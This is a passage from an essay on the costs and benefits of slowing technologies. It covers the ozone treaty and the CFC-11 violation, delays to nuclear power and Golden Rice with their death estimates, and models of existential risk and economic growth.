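CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they are safe to use in a kitchen but last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, this "ozone hole" forms there because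 a ring of strong winds traps very cold air, and clouds that form in that air speed up the destruction.

### What the treaty required

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer. The limits covered production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and buying CFCs abroad.

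The treaty also required members to stop trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Negotiators considered a further ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. Experts judged it unworkable, because customs officers cannot tell from a circuit board whether the factory cleaned it with CFCs.

In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover the extra costs of compliance for poorer ones. It had received more than $2.5 billion by 2009. India, which was planning to expand its CFC production, at first refused to join the protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined in 1992, a year after China.

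The first targets were too weak to save the ozone layer, but the treaty's members had made them easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly review the evidence and the available substitutes. Members can then bring forward the deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers without every country having to ratify the change. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, counts seven such revisions in the first 11 years.

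### Why joining paid once others had joined

Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed what a country could gain by staying out of the protocol. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) describe a later model of his. A small example in the same form shows how it works.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 6 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, itself included. Without trade restrictions, a country that joins the treaty pays 6 and gets back 2, so it is better off by 4 if it stays out, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gets 0 if all ten stay out but would get 14 if all ten joined.

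Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that a country loses 1 for each trading partner it loses. A member then loses 1 for every non-member, and a non-member loses 1 for every member.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 |

A country does better by staying out until seven others have joined. After that it does better by joining, and the advantage grows with each further member. The game now has two equilibria, one with everybody in and one with everybody out, as in a stag hunt. A fund that pays a country's cost of 6 lowers that country's tipping point from seven other members to four.

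The trade restrictions could not have started the process, because they hurt the first country to join most. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, similarly find that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game at best. The ozone treaty got past this stage partly because it came into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to cut off trade alone. Some influential countries also expected to gain even by acting alone, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes. For them, avoiding skin cancer at home was worth more than the cost of replacing CFCs. These countries never faced a prisoner's dilemma, and the trade restrictions mattered more for those that did.

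Barrett thinks members would have carried out the threat to stop trading, because otherwise CFC production would have moved to non-members and undone the cuts. They did not have to, because every country eventually joined. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed, since the fund was set up at about the same time and also gave India and China a reason to join.

### Substitutes and the companies that made them

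DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, spent more than a decade opposing strict limits on them. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new American regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so, as in the instability argument, a company that switched alone would have lost its customers to competitors that had not.

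DuPont backed international limits in 1986 and resumed its research. By then American producers feared new rules at home and preferred ones that would also bind their European and Japanese competitors. In March 1988, after a panel of scientists found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont fought limits on ozone-destroying chemicals for years, changed its position when regulation looked likely, and promised a full phase-out only after governments had signed the treaty. This sequence does not suggest that it planned the ban for profit, but there is some truth in the cynical view that it supported the ban in order to sell something more expensive. Barrett observes that the companies making the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to develop replacements, and that the treaty opened a market for the new products while it closed the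 old one.

Substitutes became available partly because of the restrictions. Some were simple. Spray cans could use other propellants, and electronics firms found they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. For refrigeration and insulation, companies had to develop new chemicals and build factories to make them. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett describes how the treaty's reviews encouraged this. Once engineers had found an alternative for some use, members could ban the old chemical, so a company that invented a good alternative could expect a guaranteed market.

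The first replacements also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage ozone too, though less, and members are phasing them out as well. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members extended the treaty to cut HFCs. Members could restrict each generation of chemicals largely because another was ready to replace it.

### The CFC-11 violation

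Barrett called compliance with the treaty nearly perfect, which was generous even at the time. Smugglers had sold large amounts of CFCs in the United States in the 1990s, and Russia missed its deadline, closing its last CFC factories only in 2000 with the help of foreign money. The most serious known violation happened after Barrett's assessment.

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for making foam insulation. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the worldwide ban took effect in 2010. Old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but emissions should have fallen each year. Using air samples from remote sites, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that emissions had instead risen from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014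 to 2016. The increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, was about 4 per cent of peak emissions, in the late 1980s.

They first noticed that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only half as fast as before. That alone did not prove that anyone was cheating, because a change in the winds that carry the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, could have had the same effect. Three further pieces of evidence pointed to new emissions:

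- The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which suggested a new source in the north. No simulation with constant emissions reproduced this growth.
- At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. It had not done so before 2013.
- Old foam could explain the increase only if the share of its gas escaping each year had doubled in 15 years, which was improbable.

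Montzka and colleagues said changes in winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase. They concluded that the rest probably came from unreported new production.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used measurements from two stations close enough to pick up plumes of polluted air, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how they combined these measurements with weather data to work out where the plumes had started. Emissions from eastern China, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than before 2013. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's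 *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because many other regions had few stations that could detect their emissions.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China and found that foam makers were widely and illegally using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. By 2019 annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to 5,000, which was below their level before the violation. Global emissions also returned to roughly their earlier level.

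Public exposure may not be the only reason CFC-11 emissions fell. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, fell in eastern China one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, possibly before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018.

### Why the air was enough

Scientists could detect the violation without inspecting factories because CFC-11 has no natural source, stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world. Legal production was also close to zero, so any large new source would eventually show up in clean air thousands of miles away. By contrast, the Soviet biological weapons programme released nothing that outsiders could routinely measure.

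Detection was still slow. Emissions began to rise around 2013, so it took about five years to publish evidence of the violation and six to find the region responsible. Air samples also can detect only the gas that has escaped. By 2019, foam and other products in eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before the violation, several times the extra amount that had already leaked from the region.

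A delay of five or six years would ruin an arms agreement if countries had only months to respond to a violation. Here it did little harm, because the cheats were saving money on foam and could not use their advantage to overpower anyone. The Chinese government also had no evident interest in protecting them, since they were breaking Chinese law and stopping them cost the country very little. The violation is therefore better evidence about policing private firms than about deterring a government determined to cheat.

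### The state of the ozone layer

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish an assessment of the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 assessment's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their current policies. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

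The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone loss of 36.7 million tons against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong and persistent polar winds, and considers the ozone layer's recovery on track.

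Recovery could still be slower than the 2022 dates suggest. The treaty lets companies make ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that little will escape. According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising emissions from this exempt production, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. WMO also warned in September that the world is losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). If the stations that measure CFCs suffered similar losses, a new violation could go unnoticed for longer than the previous one did.

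### Favourable conditions

CFCs were about as easy to restrict as any product that companies compete to sell. A few large chemical companies made most of the supply, so governments had few producers to persuade or police. Replacing CFCs cost little compared with the harm they did. That harm was easy to explain to voters, since more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer, and every country stood to suffer from it. No country's security depended on CFCs, so governments didn't face the kind of military pressure that drove Sweden to build railways.

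The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, lacked such conditions. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but Barrett points out that a country could escape this by insisting on a generous new limit before agreeing to take part again. He concludes that the ozone treaty's design made a huge difference. The design probably did help, but Kyoto dealt with fossil fuels, which were far harder to replace than ozone-destroying chemicals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the ozone treaty's success was due to its design rather than to an easier problem.

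The ozone case mostly supports Barnett and colleagues' view that countries can give up what they can easily replace, though in 1987 several of the replacements for CFCs were not yet on sale. Governments committed to halving CFC use before industry had shown that it could do without CFCs, and they agreed to end CFC use only as the alternatives became available.

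## Nuclear power and Golden Rice: what slowing a useful technology cost

Giving up CFCs cost little, because chemical companies soon had replacements to sell. Other slowdowns have had much worse consequences. From the 1970s most rich democracies built fewer and fewer nuclear power stations, although reactors kill far fewer people than the coal plants they can replace. Golden Rice is genetically engineered to supply beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. It dates from 2000, but hardly anyone eats it. Domestic politics, costs and technical trouble held back both technologies, without any international agreement. Economists have tried to estimate how many people died because of the delays.

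### The fall in reactor construction

The United States issued 23 permits to build reactors in 1974, 13 in 1978, two in 1979 and none in the next five years, according to a licensing history from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Worldwide, 234 reactors were under construction in 1979, more than ever before or since, but 48 of them never supplied electricity. No country began building a reactor in 1995.

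Nuclear output kept growing for a long time because companies finished many of the reactors they had started and ran them better. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, an industry survey, reports a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) for 2025. But nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 9 per cent.

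The dates only partly support the common view that accidents slowed nuclear power. The first serious accident at an American power station, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, happened in March 1979, but American power companies had put off about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report from the time that attributed the delays to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

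*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), gives more weight to the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. They find that in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, the number of working reactors grew much more slowly after that year, especially in democracies. But a reactor that opened in 1988 had usually been decided on in the 1970s. American regulators had stopped issuing permits years before Chernobyl, so the accident cannot explain most of the American decline.

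Their evidence on the political response to the accident is more persuasive. After 1986, but not before, the same member of Congress voted against nuclear power more often when fossil fuel companies donated more. These donations also seem to have grown by about 40 per cent relative to those of other firms, though the statistical evidence is weak. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The fossil fuel companies and miners' unions were vested interests of the kind Mokyr described, and they used a real fear to hold back a competitor.

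### How much regulation explains

Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, makes the most ambitious claim about regulation and protest. In *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (Lang, 2017), he finds that building costs fell as the industry gained experience until about 1967 and rose afterwards in seven countries. He calculates that if the early trend had continued, nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much and would have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015.

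A 13-year trend in a young industry is limited evidence for that conclusion. Manufacturers sold several American reactors of the mid-1960s at fixed prices and lost money on them, so early prices are a doubtful guide to actual costs. The rise also began before the best-known American regulatory shock, a 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which made regulators examine environmental effects more thoroughly. The litigation around it contributed to a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*.

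Regulation did raise the cost of nuclear plants. Makarin and colleagues describe how American regulators changed their requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while interest on their loans mounted. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Philip Eash-Gates found that most of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision. Some of the extra engineering was a response to new rules, so the finding does not cleanly separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

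The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* found that nuclear construction costs have declined in China, whereas they mostly rose in the West. Stable rules and repeated use of the same designs are plausible reasons, but so are lower wages and state finance, which have nothing to do with how strict a regulator is.

Jeffrey Merrifield, a former member of the NRC, told Congress that many recent closures of American nuclear plants were due to falling gas prices, subsidised renewable power or both (Merrifield, 2020). That helps to explain why old plants shut in the 2010s, but not why companies stopped ordering new ones forty years earlier. Regulation probably made American reactors a good deal more expensive than they had to be, but nobody has shown how much of the decline in orders it caused. Orders would have dropped a lot anyway, because forecasts of electricity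 demand were falling in 1974.

### Counting the deaths

The standard estimate of how many deaths nuclear power has prevented comes from *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013). It uses published death rates for each source of electricity, which are based mainly on European data and cover accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste. The last column below multiplies the paper's average death rates by the yearly output of a large reactor, about 7.4 terawatt-hours.

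| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 212 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 21 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | 0.5 |

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that without reactors, coal would have replaced about 95 per cent of nuclear electricity and gas the rest. They therefore estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. The death rates they used for coal and gas could be too high or too low by a factor of four, and almost the whole estimate depends on the assumption that coal would have replaced nuclear power.

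Their figure covers only the benefit of the reactors that people built. The benefit lost because other reactors were not built is harder to estimate. If nuclear power had kept its 17 per cent share of the world's electricity, it would have produced about 2,400 terawatt-hours more in 2025. Kharecha and Hansen's rates imply about 69,000 extra deaths that year if coal made up the difference, and about 6,600 if gas did. There would have been very few if wind and solar did.

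Makarin and colleagues get a far larger number, 318 million years of life lost since 1986. They multiply 389 missing plants by about 816,000 life-years each, which they derive from satellite measurements of air pollution near plants that opened after 2000. They warn readers not to take the result literally, with good reason. If each death means ten lost years of life, the total is about 32 million deaths, 17 times as many as Kharecha and Hansen estimate all the world's reactors prevented over four decades. Makarin and colleagues also get the 389 plants by attributing the whole slowdown to Chernobyl.

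Studies of particular shutdowns are more reliable, because the plants existed and researchers can observe what replaced them. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany immediately closed almost half of its 17 reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used machine learning to estimate how much each of the country's power plants would have generated had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper puts the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 such deaths a year.

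Each death is therefore valued at about $7.6 million, and a lower value would make the total much smaller. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

Japan closed all its reactors for a time after Fukushima and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that households used less energy in response, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. In a brief on the study, Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation and about 130 projected eventually from radiation. If the cities they studied are typical of the country, the higher prices probably caused more deaths within four years than the evacuation and radiation combined.

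The abstract of the version published in 2021 leaves out this comparison, perhaps because it depends on extrapolating to the rest of Japan. The deaths in the study came from higher prices, whereas the German ones came from air pollution. A government can shield poor households from a price rise but not from the smoke of a coal plant upwind. The study does not count deaths from air pollution, so the toll of the Japanese closures was probably higher than its estimate.

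### What closing reactors avoided

Building fewer reactors may also have prevented some harm, which has to be weighed against these deaths. Chernobyl's clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion, according to Makarin and colleagues, and in 1991 it took up 22 per cent of Belarus's national budget. The number of deaths is in dispute. Kharecha and Hansen cite a United Nations committee that could firmly attribute 43 deaths to radiation by 2006. A group of UN agencies projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from it, which is still far fewer than coal has killed.

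The cost of an accident is a more serious objection. The Japanese government puts the cost of Fukushima at more than 23 trillion yen, or roughly €150 billion. At €3 billion a year, Germany's phase-out would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 50 years. The world has had two accidents of the highest severity in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors together would have one in about 600 years. An accident near a large German city could cost several times as much as Fukushima, but it would have to cost about 12 times as much for the phase-out to pay for itself.

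Jarvis and colleagues found in 2019 that even the highest estimates of the savings on accidents and waste were far below $12 billion a year. But waste remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and a yearly figure doesn't settle what we owe people that far in the future.

The risk from nuclear weapons is the hardest part to estimate, and Kharecha and Hansen leave it out, although a reactor meant for peaceful use can contribute to a bomb, as one did in India. If many more reactors had raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 10 million people by 0.7 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel out the 69,000 lives a year in the calculation above. An increase that large seems unlikely, since 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985 were in democracies, and several of these countries already had the bomb or American protection. The case for restraint is much stronger for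 enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make bomb material, than for power stations.

The slowdown also reduced safety. Countries that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running, and Makarin and colleagues find that small accidents become more likely as a reactor ages. The World Nuclear Association sees no decline in how much electricity old reactors produce, but that doesn't measure their safety.

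### Golden Rice

In January 2000, the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced a rice whose grains contained beta-carotene. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children under five every year, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited by the farming blog SAIFood. Many of these children live where rice is the main food.

The first version of Golden Rice held too little beta-carotene to help much. In 2005 researchers at the company Syngenta reported one with up to 23 times as much, and breeders began crossing the trait into varieties that Asian farmers grow. The line they chose gave disappointing yields in Philippine field trials, so they had to start again with another line. Protesters tore up one of the trial plots in 2013.

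Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States accepted Golden Rice as safe to eat in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it, but its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, citing scientific uncertainty about the rice's effects on health and the environment. Bangladesh received an application in 2017 and had still not decided by April 2024. According to SAIFood, India has refused even field tests since 2002.

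Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated India's losses from the delay. They treat approval as a real option, a decision that a regulator can postpone but not easily reverse. A cautious regulator who may learn more next year should wait unless the expected benefits exceed the expected harms by some margin. If that margin is a factor of two, for example, postponing a rice worth $400 million a year makes sense only if its feared harms exceed $200 million a year. They infer from India's delay that the feared harms must have been at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They estimate the health loss over that time at about 1.4 million years of life.

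The Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice opposition cost $2b and 1.4m 'life years' over 10 years* reported the first figure as a $2 billion loss, but strictly it is the amount of harm people would have had to fear for the delay to make sense. The second figure, 1.4 million life years, is based on the assumption that a useful rice was ready soon after 2000, which it was not.

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover went further, arguing in 2016 that activists were not to blame, because breeders had not yet produced a Golden Rice that yielded as well as ordinary varieties. Greenpeace has called the rice a failure because it had no effect on vitamin A deficiency in almost 20 years. Potrykus replies that the opposition caused the failure, according to *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, an opinion piece in Eco-Business. In their answer to critics, Wesseler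 and Zilberman (2016) maintained that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years.

Both explanations are partly true and hard to separate. Breeders discover poor yields by growing rice in fields, which India did not permit. But the worst setback happened in the Philippines, where trials went ahead. Easier rules in India might therefore have brought the rice to farmers several years sooner, although they could hardly have done so by 2002. The 1.4 million life-years are best read as an estimate of what a finished Golden Rice could have saved in a decade.

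### Why rivals did not overtake the countries that held back

If countries that hold back a technology lose ground to those that don't, China and South Korea should have gained an important advantage over Germany or the United States by building reactors. China had 64 reactors in September 2026 and 37 more under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). South Korea's 26 reactors supply almost a third of its electricity, according to Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world*. Construction began on ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

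Yet reactors supply only about 5 per cent of China's electricity, so they can't have contributed much to its economic rise. China has also put far more effort into solar power. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, a critical account, reports that China added 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025, compared with about 275 gigawatts of solar in 11 months. A gigawatt of solar panels produces perhaps a sixth as much electricity as a gigawatt of reactors, so the new solar panels would produce about 18 times as much as the new reactors.

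Holding back was also cheap relative to Germany's economy. Jarvis and colleagues' range of €3 billion to €8 billion is about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the country's yearly output. Germany lost a great deal of money and many lives, but no neighbour could use that loss to overpower it. A country that changes its mind can also buy a reactor from one that kept building them, so holding back is reversible, though starting late is expensive. Russia is building 20 reactors around the world, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026).

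The countries that slowed down did lose their reactor-building industry. The IEA reports that 94 per cent of the reactors begun in the past decade are of Chinese or Russian design. American builders were out of practice, and the estimate for two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. Admiral Beatty had feared a similar loss of skill in idle shipyards.

In Taiwan, domestic politics outweighed a foreign threat. The island closed its last reactor in 2025, even though it imports nearly all its fuel and could face a Chinese blockade, which reactors would withstand better than gas plants. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* traces the closure to Taiwan's years of authoritarian rule, when the government built the reactors with little regard for local objections. Opposition to them became part of the democracy movement and later of the governing party's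 identity.

Elsewhere, governments have begun to support nuclear power again. The United States aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, and in March 2026 one of its officials cited AI's demand for electricity as a reason. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". By September, 38 countries had endorsed a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Concerns about energy security since the outbreak of war with Iran, and China and Russia's lead in building reactors, have strengthened the case for nuclear power. Sweden's turn to railways in 1853 followed a similar pattern.

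So far the reversal consists mostly of plans. The World Nuclear Association estimates that meeting the goal would take about six times as many construction starts a year as now. More than a third of the capacity that governments want for 2050 is not yet tied to an identified project. Private investors remain wary, and Weibezahn, Steigerwald and Aghahosseini (2026) note that new ways of financing reactors increasingly shift the risk to taxpayers and electricity customers.

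### Thinly spread costs and good reasons

The German phase-out could last because so few people noticed the harm it did them. It caused 1,100 deaths a year, about one for every 75,000 inhabitants, and no family could know that its own loss was among them. Higher prices also raised the profits of most electricity producers, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, so the companies best placed to complain had little reason to. A minister who keeps a reactor open will be blamed if it melts down, but one who closes it is unlikely to be blamed for deaths from coal smoke, because nobody can identify the victims.

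Golden Rice has even fewer powerful supporters. Its developers license it free to poor farmers, so no company stands to make much from it, and no government gains an advantage over a rival by feeding it to children. India's refusal may therefore last, whether or not it was right.

A wise slowdown should respond to evidence, as the American rules on recombinant DNA did. Caution about reactors was reasonable in 1975, when nobody knew how often they would fail. By 2011 people had decades of experience with both reactors and coal, and the German government could have closed its coal plants first, even if it still feared reactors. Refusing field tests of a new rice is even harder to defend as caution, because people need those tests to find out whether the rice is harmful.

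## Whether standing still is safe, and what delay costs

Germany's nuclear phase-out cost the country a small fraction of its yearly output. Slowing technological progress as a whole would cost far more, because growth compounds. Income that grows by 2 per cent a year is 2.69 times as high after fifty years. At 1 per cent it is only 1.64 times as high, which leaves people about 39 per cent poorer than they would have been. If growth then returned to 2 per cent, income would stay about 25 years behind its old path.

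Some people would accept that loss in exchange for a lower chance of human extinction, but a general slowdown might not lower that chance. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who later argued against AI treaties, made an early version of this objection in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). He has since reworked the paper with the economist Philip Trammell, keeping the title. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that earlier studies assumed stagnation to be perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, they argue, the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

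### How danger adds up

The argument concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the mathematics in a draft from December 2024. If δ is the hazard rate, the chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = e^(−X(t)), where X(t) = ∫ δ ds from 0 to t.

Cumulative risk, X, is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if this area is finite, so the hazard rate must fall towards zero fast enough to keep it finite. A constant hazard rate, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain.

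Suppose that today's technology carries a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If progress continues, new technology raises this to 0.6 per cent for fifty years, after which better protection removes the danger for good. The numbers are invented, but they show what is at stake:

| Years from now | Chance of survival if progress stops | Chance of survival if progress continues |
|---|---|---|
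| 50 | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 82% | 74% |
| 150 | 74% | 74% |
| 500 | 37% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |

Standing still looks better for roughly the first 150 years, longer than anyone now alive can expect to live without new medicine. After that it looks worse and worse. If the risk peaked at 3 per cent a year instead of 0.6, progress would leave only a 22 per cent chance of survival, and standing still would look better for about 750 years. A reader raised a similar objection in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, arguing that stagnation might be the better choice if today's risk is low and the coming peak is very high.

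Whether going faster helps depends on the kind of danger. State risk accumulates for as long as a given level of technology exists, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries have nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, and doesn't depend on how long people then stay there. For instance, some physicists worried before the first nuclear test that it would ignite the atmosphere, according to *Securing posterity* in Works in Progress. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the term "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord and notes that Bostrom had earlier called it "step risk".

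Now suppose people make the technological progress of the fifty dangerous years in only 25. If the danger is state risk, they face the yearly hazard of 0.6 per cent for half as long, and their chance of surviving for good rises from 74 to about 86 per cent. If it is transition risk, they take the same dangerous steps in half the time, so the yearly hazard doubles to 1.2 per cent and their chance of surviving stays at 74 per cent.

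For state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the general result by adding up the danger over levels of technology, A, instead of over years:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The faster technology advances through a given level, the less time people spend at that level and the less danger it adds. This holds even while the hazard rate is rising, so an acceleration can make each of the next few years more dangerous and still improve the chance of long-run survival. Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help for long. The world of 1924 may have been much safer than today's, but people who returned to it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

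If technology never makes the world safe, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of permanent survival is zero at any speed of progress, so acceleration cannot reduce that chance. But acceleration could bring the catastrophe forward by centuries, and most people would care about that.

### Why wealth might bring safety

The calculation so far assumes that safety comes after the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. When a harm first grows with income and later shrinks, economists call the pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in models of pollution.

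In the model, a planner decides how much of society's potential consumption to sacrifice. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and the planner allows a fraction x of it, so consumption is C = xA. The hazard rate is

δ = kA^α x^β,

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the danger, and a smaller x lowers it. β is larger than α, so society can always reduce the danger as technology improves by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains on safety.

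At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner sacrifices none of it and the hazard rate rises. As people get richer, the sacrifice hurts less and there is a better future to protect, so at some point the planner begins to cut x. Whether the hazard rate then falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1.5, a common estimate, giving up 1 per cent of consumption hurts about 29 per cent less each time consumption doubles, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The planner therefore keeps cutting x, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate does not fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain in the end.

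Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with 2 per cent growth and a current hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year. The danger peaks in about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving for good is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because, on their figures, less than a tenth of the remaining risk falls before the peak. In the long run the hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve, so the "time of perils", a term they take from earlier writers, would last for centuries.

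In the model, faster growth also leads people to pay for more safety now, because they expect a richer future and so have more to lose. But growth can be too slow to prevent catastrophe even if it never stops. With the simulation's values, catastrophe becomes certain if technology improves by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

### When going faster is more dangerous

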